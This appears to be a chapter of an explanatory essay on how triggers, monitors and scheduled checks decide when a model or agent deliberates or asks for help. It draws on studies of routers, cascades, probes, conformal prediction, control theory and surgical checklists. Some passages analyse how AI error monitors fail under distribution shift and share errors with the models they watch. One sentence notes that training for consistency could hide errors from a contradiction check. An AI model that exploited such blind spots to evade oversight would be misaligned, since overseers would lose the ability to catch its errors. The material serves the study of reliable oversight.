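When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, none of the practical triggers clearly beat asking for help at random. There is a general reason to expect such failures. A trigger is itself a fast response that past situations have shaped, so it may go wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as the default it monitors. The argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger that runs all the time has to be cheap, so it depends on only a few features of the situation.
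2. Past cases determined which features it uses, how it weighs them, or where its threshold lies.
3. A distribution shift can change those features, or change how they relate to error.
4. So the trigger can fail when the default fails.

This is a weak conclusion, because it concerns only what can happen. It is tempting to draw a stronger one, that the trigger will fail together with the default, but the premises don't support it. The difference shows up in the share of cases that end in an unnoticed error:

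P(unnoticed error) = P(default wrong) × P(trigger does not fire, given that the default is wrong)

Suppose that after a shift the default is wrong in 20% of cases. A trigger that misses 10% of those errors leaves 2% of cases wrong and unnoticed, while one that misses 90% leaves 18%. A trigger will miss 90% of the errors if its signal is no longer related to error and it fires on a random 10% of cases.

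When the default and the trigger both get worse, unnoticed errors increase faster than the default's errors. If the default was wrong in 2% of cases before the shift and the trigger missed 10% of those errors, 0.2% of cases had unnoticed errors. If the default is now wrong in 20% of cases and the trigger misses 90% of those errors, the figure is 18%. Unnoticed errors have risen ninetyfold, although the default's error rate has risen only tenfold.

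### Cheap features and past cases

The premise that triggers take little effort is mostly true, because a trigger that analysed each situation thoroughly would already be deliberating, which is also the reason for the switch problem. The main exceptions are tasks where testing an answer is much easier than finding one. A program that runs repaired code on test cases checks the answer itself, but only for the cases that someone wrote tests for.

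The router that sent nearly every question to the smallest language model shows how little a trigger can learn from its past cases. Two of its three versions in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* used only simple features, such as a question's length, its punctuation and whether it contained a question word. They trained on 12,000 general instructions from a set that averaged 27 tokens, but the medical questions that later exposed the problem averaged 211. The routers still sent nearly every question to the smallest model when the researchers replaced the features with random ones or shuffled the correct choices, so they had learned only that the smallest model was usually good enough.

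Hand-set rules also rest on the premise about past cases, because their designers relied on experience even though nobody trained the rules. SwiftSage's limit of five steps without reward suits tasks in which rewards normally come that often, and Gavenski and colleagues took their uncertainty threshold of 0.1 from validation maps. A written rule does have an advantage over learned weights in that its designer can state the reason for it, so someone else can check whether that reason still holds.

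A few rules depend on logic instead of experience. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a model pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, and no distribution shift can change that. The check misses errors where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would lower that proportion without necessarily making the model more accurate.

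### What happens to signals after a shift

In a cascade of two image classifiers, the trigger fired less often on damaged images, even though errors were more common. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested a cascade that escalated an image to the large classifier whenever the small one's top-class probability was below 0.7, a threshold carried over from an earlier system. On a dataset with ten kinds of object, when the images in a sequence got gradually worse, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, and the share of images escalated fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. The cascade's answers also changed less from one image to the next, which made it look more stable even though it was less reliable.

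The same experiments show why a failed trigger and a failed fallback need different remedies. Under light noise, the large classifier was still right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the small one, so escalating images to it could improve accuracy a lot. But noise reduced the trigger's score for choosing which images to escalate from 0.69 to about 0.35, where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect choice. With 100 kinds of object and severe noise, both classifiers were right less than 10% of the time, so no trigger could have helped.

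Probes trained to predict errors from a language model's internal activity have a similar weakness. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared several and found that they predicted errors well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, with one exception, none beat a simple score that needs no training on right and wrong answers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well between datasets on the same subject, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics.

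Other learned triggers work almost as well after a shift. *LLM Router* (2026) describes six routers trained on science and engineering questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences. Four were 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than when trained on the full range of subjects, and the other two were 4.1 and 5.7 points less accurate. The router that lost the most had been the best of the six with full training, so performance on familiar data would have been a poor guide to choosing among them. However, all the questions came from one benchmark, and the main router's designers do not expect it to work well on radically different ones. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* also found that researchers had evaluated few routing methods on shifted data.

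A trigger can get worse because the default gets better. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model judged from a low front camera whether it had succeeded. In one common failure, the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor. The gap was easy to see if the cube was higher than the tray's rim, but the rim could hide a smaller gap. In a separate test, the model wrongly judged 148 of 160 low failures successful, but none of 160 high ones.

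Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0% and left low failures as a larger share of the remaining failures. The unchanged judge then wrongly accepted 50.0% of the remaining failures of this kind, up from 31.1%. Because these failures had become much rarer, the ones it accepted still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. Part of the rise in the judge's miss rate came from the fitting procedure, since refitting the arm's controller to all its attempts, good and bad, raised the rate to 41.4%.

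These results support the weak conclusion but count against the strong one as a general rule. After a shift, the proportion of errors that a trigger misses can range from almost the same as before to as high as chance would give, or higher.

### Triggers with different inputs

If the trigger and the default use the same information, they will probably miss the same errors. This is a reason to give them different inputs, as Labiosa and Hanna did by withholding the raw state from their meta-policy. In the tray task, a contact sensor in the gripper would register the cube however low the arm held it.

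Different detectors can also catch different kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a robot monitor that combines a statistical test for erratic movements with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress. The statistical test alone would miss a robot that moved smoothly towards the wrong object. Sentinel's designers acknowledge that some failures may fit neither category.

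For language models, the different input can come from another model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) passes one model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable the answer's words are under that second model. This signal doesn't use the first model's confidence, so it can expose a confident error as long as the second model doesn't share it.

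Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their mistakes are correlated, especially among the more accurate models and those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

### A monitor for the monitor

Another common proposal is to add a second monitor that checks the cases the trigger lets through. This helps only to the extent that the two miss different errors. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, and it applies equally well to two monitors. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the default's errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

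p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the default is again wrong in 20% of cases and each monitor misses 10% of its errors:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both monitors miss | Cases that end in an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |

With a correlation of 1, the second monitor adds nothing, and neither would a third or a tenth that missed the same errors.

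Pairing models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors but does little to reduce the number of errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Using internal activity instead of written answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the judgements were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as before.

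Correlations of this size are well below 1, so a second model usually catches some of the first model's errors. But the overlap can be much greater among confident errors, which a confidence trigger lets through. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared fast classifiers with slower language models at marking work against written criteria. When a fast classifier called Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Escalating Jev's uncertain cases to one of the faster language models never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct labels. Some of these shared errors may reflect a difference in standards, because most of the judges marked more strictly than the human raters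 who supplied the labels.

### Triggers that use outcomes

A trigger can measure errors directly instead of relying on the uncertain link between features and error. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a test that monitors a model's losses as results arrive and raises an alarm when their level becomes unacceptably high. The test limits the probability of a false alarm even though it runs continuously, and it doesn't restrict the form of the shift. Its designers still have to choose which losses to measure and how much deterioration to tolerate, but a shift can't break the connection between losses and error.

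The test is reliable, but it can detect errors only after they have happened and someone has supplied the correct answers. A bank might wait years to learn that it had approved the wrong loans. A warning from the test also applies to the model's performance as a whole, so it doesn't identify which of today's decisions need more thought.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to avoid the wait by raising the alarm from the new inputs alone. But *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the shift, it is impossible to determine a model's accuracy on new inputs from those inputs alone. Suppose a clinic starts seeing more patients with coughs. A disease that causes coughs may have become more common, or the clinic may be attracting patients who cough for other reasons. The symptom records could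 be identical in both cases, yet a diagnostic program would make different numbers of errors. Any method that estimates accuracy from the records must assume one of these explanations.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) combines features with outcomes. After every episode, it refits the last layer of a robot's failure monitor to the outcome, so the monitor's advance warnings are based on recent cases.

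### Learners that may say "I don't know"

Some triggers come with proofs, and each proof depends on assumptions about what stays the same. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines *KWIK* learning, in which the learner may decline to answer but must not be wrong. The learner starts with a set H of possible rules that includes the true one. An opponent can choose the inputs in any order. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", in which case it receives the answer, possibly with noise. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" responses must also stay below a fixed bound.

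If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, the learner can keep a list of every rule in H that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining rules agree about a new input, the learner outputs their answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and deletes the rules that turn out to be wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so the learner can output it at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the owner of a bar. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times when predicting whether a fight will break out, even though the regulars can form 1,024 different groups. The guarantee covers groups that have never met before, because it doesn't depend on which groups are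 common.

It does depend on the rule staying the same. Suppose the owner has narrowed the list to one pair, and then the peacemaker stops intervening. With only one rule left, the learner has no conflicting predictions to make it say "I don't know", so it predicts a quiet evening every time. It receives answers only after saying "I don't know", so even a fight would not correct it.

A learner that must never be wrong may also have to ask a great many questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when certain of n features are all present. A learner that is allowed to guess will find the rule after at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to ask, by saying "I don't know", on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may both make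 mistakes and say "I don't know".

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a ranking argument to guarantee how often its sets of candidate answers contain the right one. The designer scores how badly a model's predictions fit the right answer in each of some calibration cases, then chooses a cutoff. Suppose there are 99 cases and the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. For a new case, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If all 100 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set has a 90% chance of containing that answer.

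*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses this as a trigger. A language model proposes actions for a robot, which acts if the conformal set contains one action and asks for help if it contains more. If the robot acts without asking and gets it wrong, the set left out the right action, which happens in at most 10% of cases with 90% coverage. That limit is an average over all cases, so if one request in ten involved the freezer, the robot could get all of those wrong without violating the guarantee.

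Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when exchangeability fails. They predicted ranges for how much stock prices would vary, aiming for 90% coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, a method with a fixed target failed to cover the price changes of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. Their adaptive method adjusts the target after every outcome:

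α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the desired error rate, α(t) is the target rate at step t, and γ sets how fast the target changes. The term err(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With the paper's values of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the target by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises the target by 0.0005.

The average error rate over T steps then differs from α by at most

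(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With the same values and a starting target of 0.1, this bound is 181/T. The average miss rate is therefore within 18.1 percentage points of the desired 10% after 1,000 steps, and within 1.8 points after 10,000. The bound holds for any data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee than the original, because coverage is correct only on average over the whole stream. If the target starts at 0.1, there can be up to 23 misses in a row before the set includes every possible answer. A robot that asks for help whenever its set has more than one answer would then be certain to ask.

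Twenty-three errors may be tolerable in forecasting but not in driving. The method also needs feedback about its errors. If an agent sends emails to the wrong people and nobody complains, it may record each email as a success, which raises the target, shrinks the sets and makes the agent ask for help less often.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar data

The difficulties of novelty detectors are partly a matter of mathematics. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend results they first published in 2022. They consider an algorithm that trains only on familiar data and must then classify new familiar cases and flag unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* if, as the number n of training cases grows, the algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best classifier h available, for every combination D of familiar and unfamiliar data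 under consideration:

E[loss(algorithm, D) − min loss(h, D)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0

They prove that this is impossible if every combination is allowed, except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be familiar or unfamiliar. For example, suppose a bank trains a detector on genuine banknotes, 10% of which look slightly faded, and half of all forgeries look the same. The best policy for faded notes depends on how common forgeries are:

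| Share of notes that are forged | Errors if the detector accepts faded notes | Errors if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

The genuine notes used for training are the same in both rows, so the detector cannot learn from them which policy to follow, however many there are.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are completely separate. This result applies to classes of model with limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, under which several of the negative results become positive, but some remain negative even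 without overlap.

Detection can still be learned in some cases. If the inputs are bounded and the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single classifier can come as close as desired to the best possible performance on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that might appear with it. Familiar and unfamiliar photographs can meet this condition if they differ clearly in content and style. The banknote detector would no longer meet it if forgers obtained genuine paper and ink, because their notes would then overlap with real ones.

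These theorems are about recognising unfamiliar data, so they don't directly limit a trigger that only has to catch errors. They do rule out novelty detection as a general solution, and Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

### Asking for help before a catastrophe

An irreversible mistake leaves no chance to learn from the outcome. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is its chance of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking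 fraction of steps.

In general, an agent that asks a mentor about very few situations cannot avoid catastrophe as reliably as the mentor. The possible situations may divide into many sections, with the safe action in each independent of the others, so that an answer about one section is useless in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and each wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. An agent that has asked about very few sections will guess wrongly about 500,000 times, so its chance of survival is about four in a million. A mentor who knows the safe actions would certainly survive.

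The agent can succeed if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L, and for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of limited complexity. Unless that limit is especially strict, the situations must not be too concentrated in any small region.

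Plaut and colleagues' algorithm learns a default policy from the mentor's answers. It asks for help when the default proposes an action that the mentor has never chosen in a situation close enough to the current one. It also asks at random, with a fixed probability at each step. The random questions keep the number of wrong actions small, and the distance trigger ensures that each wrong action is only slightly dangerous. They prove that, up to constants and slower-growing terms, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation.

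The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. Over a million steps, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 with 100,000 questions for one feature, and a regret of 0.52 with about 720,000 questions for ten. The expressions omit constants, so these figures indicate only the scale.

Local generalization fails when two situations look nearly the same but need opposite actions. If the features leave out a crack in a block, a cracked block and a sound one are at distance zero, and advice about one could be dangerous for the other. The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes. If the authorities have reversed the right of way at a junction, the agent's record of old advice would make the junction look safe.

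*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn high rewards when actions have permanent effects. It shows that some assumption is unavoidable, because an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which without help or prior knowledge. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a different trigger. The agent hands control to a mentor when its own estimate of its future reward falls too low, so a wrongly optimistic agent would not ask for help.

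### Which shifts a trigger can survive

Whether a trigger can work after a shift depends mainly on what evidence of the shift reaches it, and when:

| What changes | What a trigger would need |
|---|---|
| Inputs become unlike past ones in features the trigger uses | A measure of distance, or a set of possible rules, that is still valid |
| The mix of familiar kinds of case changes | Training cases of every kind |
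| The relation between features and error changes, but errors are recoverable | Prompt and honest feedback |
| Only a feature missing from the trigger's input changes | Another sensor, or a monitor with different errors |
| The correct answer changes but no input does | Outcomes, or a message from someone who knows |

Designers can prepare for the first two changes in advance. A proof exists for a changing mix of familiar cases. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes a router trained against an adversary that keeps changing the proportions of several known subjects. The router performs nearly as well on any resulting mixture as one given the mixture beforehand. The proof doesn't cover subjects absent from training.

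Even when feedback can repair the trigger, the agent will make some errors first, so this approach is unsuitable if even one error is unacceptable. The last two changes do not alter the trigger's input, so no choice of weights or threshold can detect them. The necessary information has to come from outside, and the agent may have to ask for it without any sign that it should. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the agent does this by asking questions at random, including in situations that look entirely familiar.

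## Deliberating on a schedule instead of on a signal

Asking for help at random is one form of *scheduled deliberation*, in which an agent stops to think at points that don't depend on any sign of trouble. These points can be fixed times, as when a sailor checks the ship's position every hour; fixed stages, as when a surgical team pauses before the first incision; or randomly chosen cases, as when a tax office audits one return in fifty. A distribution shift can't stop a schedule from triggering deliberation, because the schedule doesn't rely on a signal. But the agent spends time on many cases where its default is right and, unless the schedule covers every case, skips some where the default is wrong.

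### When constant thinking costs less

The simplest schedule is to deliberate every time, as a language model does if it reasons at length about every question. Whether this costs less than using a trigger depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the default is wrong
- L, the loss from an uncorrected error
- C, the cost of deliberating once
- d, the share of errors that deliberation corrects
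- h, the hit rate, or the share of errors on which the trigger fires
- f, the false-alarm rate, or the share of correct defaults on which it fires

If deliberation never spoils a correct answer, the expected costs per case are:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never deliberate | pL |
| Always deliberate | C + p(1 − d)L |
| Deliberate when the trigger fires | p(1 − hd)L + C[ph + (1 − p)f] |

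Constant deliberation costs less than the trigger when

p(1 − h)dL > C[p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The left side is the loss that constant deliberation prevents by correcting errors the trigger misses, and the right side is the effort of deliberating in every case where the trigger does not fire.

Suppose that L is 100, C is 2, d is 0.9 and f is 0.1. A shift then makes the default wrong more often and the trigger much worse at detecting it:

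| Conditions | Never | Always | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (p = 0.05, h = 0.8) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| After the shift (p = 0.4, h = 0.1) | 40 | 6 | 36.6 |

In familiar conditions, the trigger is the policy with the lowest overall loss if it catches more than about 61% of errors. After the shift, it would have to catch about 97% to beat constant deliberation. It also fires less often, in 10% of cases instead of 13.5%, so someone tracking only how often the agent deliberates might conclude that its work had become easier.

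Constant deliberation can still be worse than never deliberating. If C rises to 50, perhaps because the situation gets worse while the agent thinks, the loss after the shift is 54 with constant deliberation and 40 with none.

### How often to reconsider a plan

An agent can also deliberate at intervals. In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied how long these intervals should be. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. Their *bold* agents finished each plan before reconsidering it, while their *cautious* agents reconsidered after every step.

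The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better, because they found out sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared. Performance also depended on how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked. In later experiments that repeated and extended this work with an enhanced Tileworld, the value of sticking to a plan again varied with the environment.

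A small calculation shows how the best interval depends on the rate of change. Suppose a delivery driver checks for road closures every T minutes. Each check costs C, new closures affect the route at an average rate of λ per minute, and each one costs the driver ℓ per minute until the next check. On average the driver learns of a closure after T/2 minutes, so the cost per minute is roughly

C/T + λℓT/2

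This is lowest when T = √(2C/(λℓ)). If C is 2, ℓ is 10 and a closure occurs every 100 minutes, the driver should check about every 6.3 minutes. If closures become four times as frequent, the best interval halves to about 3.2 minutes.

Past experience shapes a schedule too, since someone has to choose the interval. But an outdated interval does limited damage. If closures became four times as frequent, a driver who kept to the 6.3-minute interval would lose only 25% more than one who switched to the best interval. In the previous example, the outdated trigger led to six times the losses of constant deliberation.

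An agent could adjust its own interval. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge used Russell and Wefald's theory of the value of computation to let an agent choose its reconsideration policy while it runs. In their experiments, this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. But it must estimate when reconsidering would be worthwhile, and those estimates can be wrong in a new environment. A fixed interval also avoids the problems that the philosopher Cariani finds in existing principles for reopening a decision, which, when they are detailed enough to use, are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute.

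### Periodic and event-triggered control

Engineers face a similar choice when they design controllers, the devices that keep a quantity such as temperature near a target. A *periodic* controller acts at fixed times, and an *event-triggered* one acts when the quantity has moved too far from the target. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two on a quantity that wanders at random around a target of zero.

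Suppose both controllers can reset x to zero instantly. If the periodic controller resets x every h time units, where h is now an interval and not a hit rate, the average squared error is h/2. If the event-triggered controller resets x whenever it reaches a distance b from zero, the average time between resets is b² and the average squared error is b²/6. If b² equals h, both controllers reset equally often on average, but the periodic controller's average squared error is three times as large. The ratio rises to about 4.7 if the periodic controller uses the conventional method, which applies a steady push between samples instead of an instant reset.

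The event-triggered controller does better because it resets x only when the error is large. The periodic controller often resets x when it is already close to zero, and at other times leaves a large error in place until the next scheduled reset.

This is a strong argument for triggers, but it assumes that the controller can observe x continuously and accurately without using any resources. The signal here is the error itself, whereas most triggers for deliberation rely on indirect evidence of error, such as low confidence. If a faulty sensor always read zero, the event-triggered controller would never act and the error would grow without limit. A periodic controller using the same sensor would do no better, so a schedule helps only if each check adds evidence that the trigger lacks.

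Real controllers need a minimum time between actions. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* found that event-triggered control can still beat periodic control under this constraint.

Other complications make a schedule work better than a signal. Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, studied a group of agents that drift apart at random and must stay close together. Each agent monitors its own state, and the whole group resets to a common point when any agent passes a threshold. Beyond a certain number of agents, periodic resets kept the group closer together for the same average number of resets, even with perfect communication. A likely reason is that in a large group some agent will soon pass the threshold by chance, even if the group hasn't spread out much.

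Delays and lost messages can also make event-triggered control worse than periodic control. Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022) found this in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* when agents used the shared network heavily.

### Mandatory pauses in surgery

The best-known schedule for human teams is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which operating teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Many of its 19 items are simple checks, such as confirming the patient's identity or counting the sponges. Others require some deliberation. Before the incision, for example, the surgeon reviews critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthesia and nursing staff raise their own concerns.

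Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at hospitals in eight cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. The study had no control group, and the staff knew researchers were watching their results.

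Ontario then provided a larger test, because the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital introduced a checklist, and found no significant change in deaths or complications. Their results are consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with one as large as Haynes and colleagues had found.

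Both studies compared one period with another. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues report a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
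| Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% | 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 1.6% | 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% | 11.5% |

The Norwegian figure of 11.5% covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. This could exaggerate the checklist's benefit, since teams may skip it in the most difficult cases. But the complication rate still fell by 7.5 percentage points across all operations after the checklist was introduced, compared with 8.4 points for those with full completion. Orthopaedic surgery also rose from 33% to 55% of operations during the trial, though the reduction remained after statistical adjustment for this and other differences.

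Later reviews favour the checklist, but their evidence is weak. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. All three found fewer deaths and complications with the checklist, and each estimated that the risk or odds of death fell by about a quarter. However, most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in all three as critically low.

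The evidence suggests that a mandatory pause can help, but requiring one is not enough. None of these studies separates the effect of deliberation from the effect of the simple checks. In Haynes and colleagues' study, the share of patients who received all six basic safety measures rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so part of the benefit may have come from doing routine things more reliably.

### Ticking the boxes

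Urbach and colleagues suggest that poor use of the checklist may explain their result. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but those reports don't show how carefully teams used it, and the province required no formal team training.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the recordings showed only 47%. On average, 76% of the people in the room paused for the checklist. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a similar discrepancy in a Belgian surgical team, which may have developed as the checklist became habitual.

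A scheduled pause can itself become a learned default. The first time a nurse asks whether the patient has any allergies, someone checks. After a thousand operations, someone may answer "no" automatically, so that the pause still takes place but involves little deliberation.

In the cost comparison, this lowers d, the share of errors that deliberation corrects. If routine reduces d from 0.9 to 0.1, constant deliberation costs 6.5 per case in familiar conditions, more than the 5 it costs never to deliberate. González Mariño also warns that a checklist used this way can create an illusion of safety, a possible harm that the formula leaves out.

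PSNet's *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* summarises a study of five British hospitals in which the checklist was effective only when teams completed it fully, which they did in 62% of cases. Full completion was associated with more than 40% lower odds of a complication. But careful teams may both complete checklists and operate more safely for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that fully completing the checklist in the other cases would have reduced complications as much.

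### Second thoughts about a diagnosis

Doctors have also tried scheduled deliberation on their own reasoning. In *deliberate reflection*, a doctor reads a case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and repeats these steps for each. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that place this procedure among the most effective and consistent ways to improve diagnostic accuracy.

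Individual trials disagree about whether reflection improves diagnostic accuracy. In a dermatology experiment, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, reflection made students more accurate but hardly changed their confidence, so their confidence was no better a guide to when they were right. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) asked 186 students to diagnose fictional cases from first impressions or after a short or long reflection. Neither the short nor the long reflection improved accuracy.

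*Cognitive forcing*, a related approach, makes people stop and check for particular biases. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a tool based on the mnemonic SLOW, which prompted doctors and medical students to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Participants worked through ten short cases online, and those in the SLOW group filled in a checklist after each one. The SLOW group averaged 2.8 correct answers, compared with 3.1 in the control group, a difference well within chance.

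The SLOW group took about 25 minutes in total, compared with 23, and this difference was not significant either. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some people clicked through the checklist to reach the next case. Only 76 of about 300 people gave usable answers, and the researchers had wanted 168, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Other results for cognitive forcing are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which debiasing training made mental health professionals better at diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, and another study in which cognitive forcing training did not reduce medical students' errors.

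O'Sullivan and Schofield's interviews with 20 other doctors and students suggest why extra thought may fail. Participants talked through the cases aloud, and as soon as they recognised a pattern, they framed the problem in terms of that pattern. In one case, which contained a hidden infection, a participant might decide early on that the patient was seeking drugs and then interpret everything else accordingly. When the first framing was wrong, it always led to an error. SLOW helped many participants reframe the problem, but they seldom changed an answer after giving it.

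A schedule determines when an agent deliberates, but deliberation that starts from the default's assumptions may only confirm the default. The chess masters who missed a shorter checkmate had the same difficulty. More time would not have helped with one of the SLOW cases, which depended on using a base rate, the overall frequency of a condition. Only one participant in either group got that case right.

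A pause is more likely to help if it brings in new evidence. The surgical checklist does this by making people look at the patient, the equipment and the scans, and by letting a nurse mention something the surgeon doesn't know. This may be one reason it has better results than private reflection, although no study has compared the two directly.

### Adding scheduled checks to a trigger

An agent can use a trigger and also deliberate on a random sample of the cases that don't set it off. With the numbers from the cost comparison, checking 10% of those cases would raise the average cost in familiar conditions from 1.67 to 1.75. After the shift, it would lower the average cost only from 36.6 to 33.5, because 90% of the errors the trigger missed would still go unchecked.

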